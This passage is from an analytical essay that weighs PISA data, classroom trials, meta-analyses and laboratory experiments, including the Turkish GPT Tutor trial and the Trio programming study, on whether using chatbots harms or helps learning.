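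A moderate tendency for weaker students to draft with AI more often would be enough to produce the whole 28-point gap, even if AI had no effect on anyone. Suppose that the stronger half of students average 575 points and the weaker half 415, which is about what a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 would give. If 59% of the students who never draft with AI come from the stronger half, they average 509. If 41% of the students who draft with it daily come from the stronger half, they average 481.

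The same arithmetic can't rule out harm. Perhaps the daily drafters would also have averaged 509 without chatbots, and drafting with AI lowered their average to 481. Or strong and weak students may have been equally keen on chatbots, but weak students lost more by using them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need these students' earlier test results to compare daily users with non-users who had started at the same level.

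Another check would be to compare subjects, since having a chatbot write essays should harm reading and writing more than mathematics. If students who draft with chatbots daily were as far behind in mathematics as in reading, that would suggest they were weaker students in general or made less effort on the test. If they were much further behind in reading, the evidence that chatbots do harm would be stronger, although poor readers may also want the most help with essays.

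PISA did not find that AI "has led to" declines in skills and test scores, although Hong writes that it did. Some people see the fall in scores over time as evidence of this, but average science scores in OECD countries fell by only 3 points between 2022 and 2025. Reading scores fell by 14 points, continuing a decline that began in about 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Schleicher also compares the results with those of PIRLS, an international reading test taken mainly by 9- and 10-year-olds, and finds that most of the fall in reading had already shown up at that age. The PIRLS tests in the comparison were from 2016 and 2021, before any of the children could have used ChatGPT.

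One trend is weak evidence that AI harms learning. Between 2022 and 2025, science scores fell by 8 points among advantaged students, who use AI more often, and rose by 5 among disadvantaged students. That is the pattern we would expect if AI held its users back, but much else changed for both groups as schools recovered from the pandemic. Advantaged students also had the largest falls in reading between 2018 and 2025, and part of that period came before chatbots.

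Schleicher compares learning to fitness, which people get from doing sport, not watching it. His argument that skills need practice may well be right, but PISA didn't measure how much practice anyone lost. He also observes that few countries would give millions of children a vaccine without clinical trials, yet they have let AI into schools with far less scrutiny. Randomised trials in schools can test the effects of chatbot use, which PISA can't do.

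### Why grades are a poor outcome

PISA at least measures unaided performance. Grades often don't, because they include coursework that students can do with AI, and the marks for that work partly reflect what the chatbot did. According to an MIT report mentioned in The Star, AI can now complete most undergraduate tasks, and the university will have to redesign its teaching and assessment as a result.

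The Star also describes a study of 27,000 Chinese students, published in June 2026, which found that using AI cut the time students spent on homework and raised their homework scores, but led to significantly worse exam results. In the terms used here, that would be a positive assisted gain with a negative lasting effect, which is the pattern for dependency. The homework scores alone would have made AI look like an amplifier. Whether and how far AI caused the worse exam results depends on how well the researchers accounted for differences between students who used it and students who didn't.

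A final grade mixes the two kinds of performance. In this invented course, coursework counts for 60% and a supervised exam for 40%:

| Student | Coursework | Exam | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on a chatbot | 82 | 52 | 70 |
| Uses no chatbot | 70 | 65 | 68 |

The chatbot user gets the better grade despite scoring 13 marks lower when working alone. If coursework counted for 40%, the chatbot user would get 64 and the other student 67. Their grades are equal when coursework counts for 52%. In a class of such students, the correlation between chatbot use and grades would be positive or negative depending on the university's marking rules, even though nobody had learned any more or less.

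A grade point average makes this worse, because it combines courses with different rules. Students who rely on chatbots may also prefer courses with a lot of coursework. If students with high dependency scores had slightly better averages, the reason could be that chatbots amplified their intelligence, that coursework hid their dependency, or that they chose easier courses.

Asking students how well they are doing doesn't solve the problem, because their answers rest largely on how capable they feel and on their recent marks, including marks for work done with AI. Some surveys instead ask students whether AI has improved their results, but students have never seen how they would have done without it.

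Official marks from supervised exams avoid most of this. Everyone in a course answers the same questions without a chatbot, and the university's records don't depend on students' memory or self-image. Take-home exams don't count as supervised. Supervised exams still reward speed and recall, cover only what the course taught, and don't measure how well someone would manage a long project with or without AI. But these faults mostly affect chatbot users and other students alike, whereas AI-assisted coursework favours the chatbot users.

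Several exams are much better than one, especially if researchers also have records of when students used a chatbot. If the heaviest users in a course are 6 marks behind on the first exam, a few weeks into term, and still 6 marks behind on the last, they were probably weaker students to begin with. If they start level and are 3 marks behind by the middle of term and 6 by the end, it looks more as though their use of AI held them back. This isn't proof, because students may turn to a chatbot as they fall behind. The records can help by showing whether a student's use went up before their marks went down or only afterwards.

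## Classroom trials of chatbots and AI tutors

The main doubt about the PISA 2025 results is that weaker students may turn to chatbots more. Randomised trials avoid this problem. In ordinary schools and universities, some trials have found harm, some have found benefit and others have found no effect.

### The Turkish mathematics trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023 in about 50 classes from grades 9 to 11. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics course.

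In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic from earlier lessons, the pupils practised problems on it, and then they took an exam with no books or AI. The three groups differed only in what they could use while practising. The control group had its textbook and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints instead of answers and guidance from teachers on each problem.

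During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

These percentages are relative to the control group's score, so 17% lower doesn't mean 17 marks lower. If the control group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both parts, the results would look like this:

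| Group | Practice | Exam without AI | Assisted gain | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 | | |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 | +14 | −5 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | 30 | +38 | 0 |

By the definitions used here, GPT Base fits the pattern for dependency and GPT Tutor was a neutral tool. The GPT Tutor group learned as much as the control group, but its marks fell further when students lost access to the AI, by 38 compared with 19 for the GPT Base group. Judging harm by the size of the drop would therefore have made GPT Tutor wrongly appear the more harmful of the two.

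Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", asking it for solutions instead of working them out. A dependency questionnaire would probably have missed the harm, because the pupils didn't notice it. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and that those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

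The trial doesn't show that hints alone made the difference, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' guidance. That guidance mattered in 2023 because GPT Base got only about half of the problems right, according to KQED. Some pupils were therefore copying or studying wrong solutions. Today's models would make few mistakes in high-school mathematics. Better explanations might reduce the harm, but reliable answers might also tempt more pupils to copy.

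Pupils took the exam straight after practising the same topic. The trial therefore shows that they learned less from a practice session, but not that they lost an existing skill or that the gap lasted.

### A Gemini trial in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 junior secondary mathematics classes. Half the classes were randomly assigned to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that coaches pupils through problems, and the other 24 kept their usual lessons. Teachers in the Gemini group were to use it in half their lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in all. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, adds that pupils worked in pairs on objectives set by the teacher and also had class discussions.

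Both groups then took the same mathematics test, presumably without Gemini, since Google and Fab AI present the scores as a measure of learning. Classes assigned to Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher. This *intention-to-treat* result counts all pupils in their assigned group, though only about 69% of the Gemini group used the tool. Counting everyone keeps the comparison fair, because pupils who choose to use a tutor may differ from those who don't.

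The estimate is imprecise because the trial had only 48 classes. The published p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that these pupils typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year.

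This is good evidence that lessons that include a chatbot can make pupils better at doing mathematics on their own. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gemini itself, because the Gemini classes also had computers, pair work and a new lesson plan. A trial would have to give both groups all three to isolate Gemini's effect.

### Khan Academy in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested a tutor for much longer, over two school years, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Low-performing pupils at these schools already had daily remedial mathematics sessions. In each school, one or two grades were randomly selected to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo switched on. Khanmigo was instructed to coach pupils and not give answers.

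The outcome was pupils' national percentile rank in mathematics on a standardised test. The test was separate from the exercises, so Khanmigo was presumably unavailable during it. Pupils in the selected grades gained 1.3 percentile ranks a term, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

Oreopoulos and Low also estimate that a full year of active participation would have raised scores by 0.14 SD. This kind of estimate is the effect of being assigned to a programme divided by how much assignment increased participation. For example, if pupils averaged half a year's participation, an average effect of 0.07 SD would imply 0.14 SD for a full year. The calculation assumes that assignment affected scores only through participation. Khan, who founded Khan Academy, calls 0.14 the number to focus on in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy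 had no part in the trial. For a school deciding whether to adopt the programme, the average effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is more useful, because many of its pupils won't participate fully either.

Neither number measures the effect of the AI. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but most hardly used it. Oreopoulos and Low write that "engagement was thin", as LA School Report notes. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way".

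A separate experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues summarise, came closer to isolating the effect of the AI. The researchers added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for US middle schools. Only pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on did significantly better on the material they had practised. The researchers found no significant overall improvement on a later test.

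### The university trial with lower grades

The worst result comes from the University of Maryland. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add an AI study assistant to their course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructors had chosen.

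Where the groups taught sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence for this difference was weaker. Their homework scores were no different or lower, and they participated 0.90 SD less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

These results are hard to attribute to the assistant, because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. By the same calculation as for Tennessee, if the loss of 0.37 SD came entirely from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades would have fallen by an average of about 2.5 SD, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. For participation,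 the fall would have to be 6 SD. Neither is believable, especially for students who opened the chatbot only once or twice.

If the effects are real, most of them must have had another cause. Students might have taken an official assistant as a sign that AI was welcome and so used ChatGPT more, or instructors might have changed how they taught. Liu and colleagues also say readers should consider the wider AI environment.

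Differences between instructors are another possible explanation. Suppose some grade more strictly than others, so that the SD of their classes' average grades is 0.4 times the SD of student grades. Two randomly chosen groups of 15 instructors would then differ by at least 0.15 SD about a third of the time, even without AI. A gap of 0.37 SD would be unusual, but the comparison within the same courses used fewer instructors, which makes large gaps more likely. Instructors also design the online activities, so students whose instructor sets fewer quizzes will complete fewer.

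Final grades also include coursework, and the control group could use ChatGPT for that too. The trial therefore compared students who had several chatbots with students who had one more, and didn't test the effect of having AI versus having none. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider launch.

### Why the results point in different directions

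| Trial | What chance assigned | Outcome | AI available for the outcome? | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Chatbot during practice | Exam on the topic | No | −17% |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Tutor during practice | Same exam | No | About zero |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of lessons | Mathematics test | Presumably not | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy with AI tutor | Standardised test | Presumably not | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
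| Maryland | Assistant on course website | Final grades | For some coursework | −0.37 SD |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The confidence interval from the Sierra Leone trial includes the Tennessee result, so the true effects in the two trials may be the same size.

Much also depends on what the AI replaced, so the same chatbot could help pupils in one setting and harm them in another. In Turkey, pupils with GPT Base could skip the practice that the control group was doing. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced part of an ordinary lesson, in classes that averaged about 37 pupils. A teacher with that many pupils can't help each of them when they get stuck, so a chatbot can add more.

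Supervision probably matters as well. Teachers in Sierra Leone chose the objectives and were in the room, and Google reports that pupils sought conceptual understanding in over 90% of conversations. In Maryland, 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% for feedback on the student's own work. Instructors there could turn on a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of term.

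University students can learn more with AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes trials with 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, with technical support, and students learned more. The learning results exclude classes that allowed AI in exams, so the gain is better evidence of unaided ability than Maryland's grades. KQED describes an earlier physics experiment at Harvard that also had a positive result with a tutor built around the course. The tutor encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer.

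### Hints against full answers

Walker and colleagues' review shows that the evidence is mixed on whether chatbots should give hints and withhold answers. By the end of June 2026, their repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Most of the 52 were randomised trials, and 42 tested tools for students. The review includes the Sierra Leone trial but not the Tennessee and Maryland trials, which had not been published by then.

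Its main conclusion fits the Turkish trial. AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. But two newer experiments found no advantage for tutors designed to hold back or to encourage reflection:

- Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Those who got the answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The hints made students feel more independent and put in more effort, without helping them learn as much.
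- Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 either a standard chatbot or one that also prompted them to think about learning strategies or why the subject was useful. The pupils learned about the same amount with each.

One difference is that the guidance in Turkey came from teachers who knew the problems, while in Cao and colleagues' study AI generated the hints and eventually revealed the answers. A bad hint may just waste time. Another difference is when students see the answer. Reading a full explanation after attempting a problem gives students ordinary feedback, but copying it beforehand replaces the attempt. However, two experiments with US students found no significant benefit from making them try first or from offering help as soon as they seemed to struggle. In a Spanish study, students whose access to AI depended on how they were doing scored higher in reading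 than students with unrestricted access, but no higher than students with no AI.

The evidence on what students ask AI for has a different weakness, because students chose their own requests. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 211 US undergraduates to study an unfamiliar technical topic with either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more, both immediately and a week later. Within that group, the gains lasted better among students who had mostly asked for explanations than among those who had mostly asked for essay drafts. The students who wanted explanations may simply have been keener to learn, as PISA's weekly users may have been.

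The view that everything depends on how people use chatbots therefore has some support, but testing its central claim would require a trial that randomly assigns people to ask for explanations or for finished work. These assignments would be hard to enforce, since anyone with a general chatbot can ask for either.

In several experiments in the review, students enjoyed working with AI more, or found the work easier, but learned no more than the comparison group, which is another reason to distrust their impressions. The US follow-ups that found lasting gains covered a week or less, so the review doesn't establish whether benefits persist.

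### Meta-analyses that found large benefits

Taken alone, the meta-analyses would seem to settle whether AI helps students learn. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. One of the best known, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan (2025), pooled 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance and a moderate one on higher-order thinking.

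The journal retracted that paper in a note published on 22 April 2026, almost a year after the original (Wang and Fan, *Retraction Note*, 2026). According to the National Education Policy Center, the editor cited discrepancies in the meta-analysis that undermined confidence in its conclusions, and Wang and Fan had not responded. The paper is no longer reliable evidence that ChatGPT improves learning.

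The retraction leaves open the more general question of whether such meta-analyses count work that students did with AI as evidence of what they had learned. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examines the outcome measures behind two large meta-analyses, one on chatbots and one on ChatGPT. The problems it discusses include measures that mix students' performance with the AI's, tests that researchers wrote themselves, and tests that matched the lesson too closely.

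A meta-analysis that included the Turkish trial would record a gain of 48% if it used GPT Base's practice scores, but a loss of 17% if it used the exam scores. Averaging the two would give a gain of about 15%, which describes neither how well pupils did with the chatbot nor how well they did without it. If enough studies report only assisted work, the pooled "effect on learning" may mostly reflect how well ChatGPT does homework.

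Comparing results by type of test doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between measurement tools or between shorter and longer interventions. But students can complete either a multiple-choice test or an essay with or without AI. Solving the problem requires comparing studies that took the AI away for the test with studies that left it available.

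Some of the underlying studies had worse problems. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and found impossible statistics and references to papers that didn't exist. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of the extra teaching.

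O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. If studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, the average of published results will be too high. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which analyses 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, found strong evidence of this bias. Results also varied so much between studies that an average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular way of using AI.

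None of this shows that AI harms learning. According to the larger analysis, a benefit is plausible but the evidence can't support recommendations, as the National Education Policy Center notes. The well-designed trials remain the better guide, though there are far fewer of them.

### Access compared with heavy reliance

Most of these trials randomised access to a tool, not heavy reliance on it. The Tennessee and Maryland trials show how different those can be. When most people offered a tutor barely use it, a trial can show whether offering it was worthwhile, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens to the few who use it all day.

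Comparing heavy and light users within a trial brings back the selection bias that randomisation removed. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, in which an Arizona school district offered 6,000 middle-school pupils an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Goblins may have helped them, or they may have been more motivated to begin with.

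The trials also measured little besides learning. Only the Turkish trial in the table reports both assisted and unaided scores, so the other three can't show how much more students could do with a tutor. None of the four shows whether people became less willing to work without AI or lost control of their use of it.

The trials also all studied learners. To test whether chatbots erode existing skills, researchers would have to start with people who are already skilled.

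*Does AI Change How Students Learn?* reports a classroom experiment that came closer to testing ordinary chatbot use. It compared two sections of a university economics course with the same instructor, assignments and exams. For a semester, one section received AI training and could use AI if students disclosed it, while the other section could not use it. With only two sections, any difference could come from which students had signed up for the morning class and which for the afternoon. Neither section had unrestricted use, so it's also unclear how the result would apply to students who use AI however they like.

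A non-randomised study of everyday use avoids some of these limits. Rismanchian and colleagues used records from an online mathematics platform in US schools and colleges. Some of its practice problems were plain text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. Walker and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems relative to graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised assessments, where using AI was harder.

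Comparing the two kinds of problem cancels out anything that affected both equally, such as lost schooling in the pandemic. Copying answers from a chatbot explains the worse performance on text problems and the shorter time spent on them better than a decline in reading does, because weaker readers would be expected to take longer. The records don't show which students copied, so they can't be used to estimate how large the loss was for the heaviest users. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science, where few platforms make such a comparison easy.

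## Laboratory experiments that take the AI away

In most of the classroom trials, students could ignore the chatbot, and many did. In a short experiment, researchers can provide an AI for every task, remove it when they choose, and record each answer that follows. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 took roughly this approach. In all three, people who had used AI did worse on at least one measure after it was removed than people who hadn't used it.

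### Four reasons for doing worse without the AI

A low score after AI use can have several causes. People may never have learned the skill, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. They may have lost a skill they once had, or they may still have it but put in less effort. Or suddenly losing the tool may disrupt them for a few minutes, as losing a calculator halfway through a tax return would. The first three can be dependency if they last, but this brief disruption isn't, because it passes.

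| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A skill never learned | The control group improves with practice, while AI users stay at their starting level |
| A skill lost | People who were good at the task get worse at it, even after a rest and with a reward for correct answers |
| Less effort | People rush or give up sooner, and a reward for correct answers closes the gap |
| The jolt of losing a tool | The gap closes after a few more problems, or people who lose an equally useful tool that isn't AI do just as badly |

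Another useful comparison group, which none of the three studies had, would spend the practice time on something unrelated and then take the same test. If AI users scored the same as this group, the AI would only have taken the place of practice. If they scored lower, using the AI would have been worse than not practicing.

### Fractions and reading after ten minutes of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. (The Liu cited here is Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University, who had no part in the Maryland trial.) Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

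The first experiment had 15 fraction problems, ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to sums with three steps. For the first 12, randomly chosen participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, though the instructions had said that the AI would be unavailable for some problems. Everyone did the last three without it. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

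The second experiment repeated this with more people and a short test beforehand. The third used reading questions of the kind found in the SAT, an American college entrance test, with five for practice and three for the final test. With the AI, people solved more fraction problems and skipped fewer than the control group. On the final problems, the order reversed:

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
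|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could meet the second requirement by copying. The exclusions therefore removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. If the 43 excluded control participants had solved about 10% of the final problems, including them would have lowered the control group's average to 57% and eliminated the gap.

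Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to fix this problem. They excluded people based on a test that everyone took beforehand without AI, and lost similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 standard deviations, which is still more than chance would usually produce. The gap was similar (78% against 85%) among people who had solved every problem in that first test.

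The evidence that people gave up sooner is weaker. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. The average of the second and third experiments, weighted by size, is an increase in skipping of about 0.17 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.31), so there was probably a small effect.

Skipping also accounts for less than half of the lower scores. The researchers counted skipped problems as wrong. If the AI group had answered the extra problems it skipped as accurately as the ones it attempted, it would have regained about 2 of the 6 points it lost in the second experiment and about 6 of the 13 it lost in the reading experiment. The rest of the loss came from wrong answers, which could reflect less skill or more haste.

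Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who is rusty at dividing fractions has to work harder on each problem, and so has more reason to skip it. Skipping was also the quickest way to finish and get paid. A bonus for each correct answer would have helped distinguish people who couldn't solve the problems from people who didn't care to.

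In the fractions experiments, a lack of practice could explain much of the gap. The control group had just spent ten minutes refreshing a rusty skill and saw the correct solution after every mistake. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem. Someone who had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier had a clear advantage over someone who had pasted in the answer.

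The reading experiment is better evidence that something other than skill changed, since adults can't have lost their ability to read after ten minutes with a chatbot. Practice may still have played a part, because nearly all the questions asked how the writer of one short text would respond to another, and the control group had already worked through five of them alone.

The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the change of screen itself disrupted people. In the second and third experiments, the control group also had a sidebar, with worked fractions or general tips on reading questions, and it too disappeared before the final problems. This makes the screens comparable, but losing three worked examples is a much smaller loss than losing a source of instant correct answers. People also had little time to adjust, since only three problems followed the removal.

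The two groups also received different instructions. In the second and third experiments, the researchers encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to take their time. In the second, they also encouraged the control group to use pen and paper. These instructions may explain some of the control group's patience.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people less persistent. When a chatbot finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels slow. People who never struggle with a problem may also never find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. Researchers could start by asking people, before the final problems, how long they expect each one to take and how likely they are to solve it.

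### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, participants who had the AI said how they had used it. The pre-AI scores below are calculated from the changes that Liu and colleagues report.

| Use of the AI | People | Correct before | Correct afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
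| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Only the people who asked for answers did worse at the end than at the start. This drop doesn't show that they lost skill, because the final problems were harder. The three problems in the first test each took one step, while the final three took two, three and one. The control group probably needed its practice just to do as well at the end as at the start.

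People chose how to use the AI, so the table is weaker evidence than it seems that everything depends on how people use it. The 37 who ignored the AI worked through the problems without it, as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher at the end. They had scored only 2 points higher on the first test, so that test didn't measure whatever set them apart, perhaps diligence. People who chose to copy answers could likewise have scored well below the control group for reasons unrelated to AI.

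Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. If the AI affected only the 61% who used it for answers, the difference between the whole groups implies that it lowered their scores by about 10 points on average, though anything from about 2 to 20 would fit the data. This supports the claim that copying answers did some harm. The estimate can't show whether hints are safe, because it assumes they are. Liu and colleagues leave that question open, and the classroom experiments with hints had mixed results.

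### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers working with a tool that was new to them. All of them used Python, a common programming language, at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The study came out of a research programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, although the assistant in it was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

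After a warm-up without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other parts of the program run. The other was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had the assistant, which could write the complete code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do, and how to find errors.

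The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. (Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%, which would make the gap 17 percentage points.) This is a much larger effect than in the experiments with fractions. With only 26 people in each group, the estimate is rough, and a true gap anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points would fit the data.

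In return, the AI group saved about two minutes out of 25, which could be chance. The real saving may have been larger, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some people spent up to 11 minutes in total talking to the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were clearly faster, largely because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for everyone, and most of the time advantage disappeared. The time saved therefore depended on how many unrelated obstacles, such as syntax, the AI could clear.

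The control group may have learned more because it ran into more errors. The typical control participant encountered three, compared with one for the typical AI user. Several of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant learning the ideas the quiz tested. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. People who rely on AI to write code may need that skill most, since they have to notice when the code is wrong.

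This study separates the four causes better than the experiments with fractions. Participants couldn't have lost skill in Trio, because they had none to begin with. The quiz was a separate stage that they knew was coming, so the AI wasn't removed in the middle of a task. The AI users may have put less effort into the quiz, but the two groups found it about equally difficult. By far the most likely explanation is that the AI users never learned the material. Unlike the pupils in the Turkish trial, some of them noticed. They rated their learning lower than the control group did, and one described feeling "lazy".

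The participants had an incentive to copy. They received a flat $150 and instructions to work as fast as they could, and they had no particular reason to care about Trio afterwards. Programmers may be right not to learn a library they need for only one afternoon, but they have more reason to understand one they expect to use for years.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

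| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

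The people who asked for explanations kept up with the control group, and the seven who asked only about concepts were also fairly quick. Programmers may be able to get the help without the harm by asking the right questions, but the best score comes from only two people, and, as Anthropic acknowledges, the analysis doesn't show that the way people used the AI caused their scores.

These numbers fit almost as well with a different explanation, that stronger programmers chose the better patterns and AI lowered everyone's score equally. The 12 people in the three better patterns averaged 69%, and the 12 in the others averaged 33%. Given how widely scores varied, the stronger half of the programmers would have averaged about 83% without AI and the weaker half about 49%. If the stronger half had all used the better patterns and AI had lowered every score by 15 points, the averages would have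 been 68% and 34%. Programmers are unlikely to have sorted themselves so neatly by ability, so the truth probably lies between the two explanations. Still, people who asked good questions may also have learned less than they would have without AI.

In the first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings, which is a concern for online research in general. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the experiments with fractions and reading, Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI tools, and because pay was fixed, participants had little to gain by cheating. If some of the control group had ChatGPT open throughout, they would still have had it for the final problems after the AI group lost its sidebar, which would have exaggerated the harm.

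### The MIT essay study

The best-known of these studies is also the hardest to interpret. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third no tools. Each person wrote three essays under the same conditions. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

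The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny voltage changes from the brain through electrodes on the scalp. *Connectivity* is a statistical estimate of how closely the signals at two electrodes are linked. Researchers calculate it separately for slower and faster rhythms, such as theta, alpha and beta. In the first three sessions, connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them a few minutes later.

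EEG connectivity can show that people's brains were doing different things during the task, which is expected when one person composes sentences and another reads and edits them. It can't show that either person has become less capable. Electrodes on a furniture mover's arms would record less activity when the mover wheels a wardrobe on a trolley than when carrying it, but that wouldn't mean the trolley had weakened the arms. Lower connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking either. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that it may reflect shifts in attention, a different strategy or lower motivation.

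The trouble with quoting also arises because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. This is a real problem for a student who is supposed to be learning the material, but it is a failure to acquire skills and knowledge rather than a failing memory. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting a sentence is a poor measure of whether someone understood their own argument. They also note that search-engine users quoted as well as people without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that mental drawbacks increase steadily with outside help.

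Their other criticisms are mostly statistical:

- The study was small. By their calculation, it needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and some comparisons of essay topics used only two to four essays per group.
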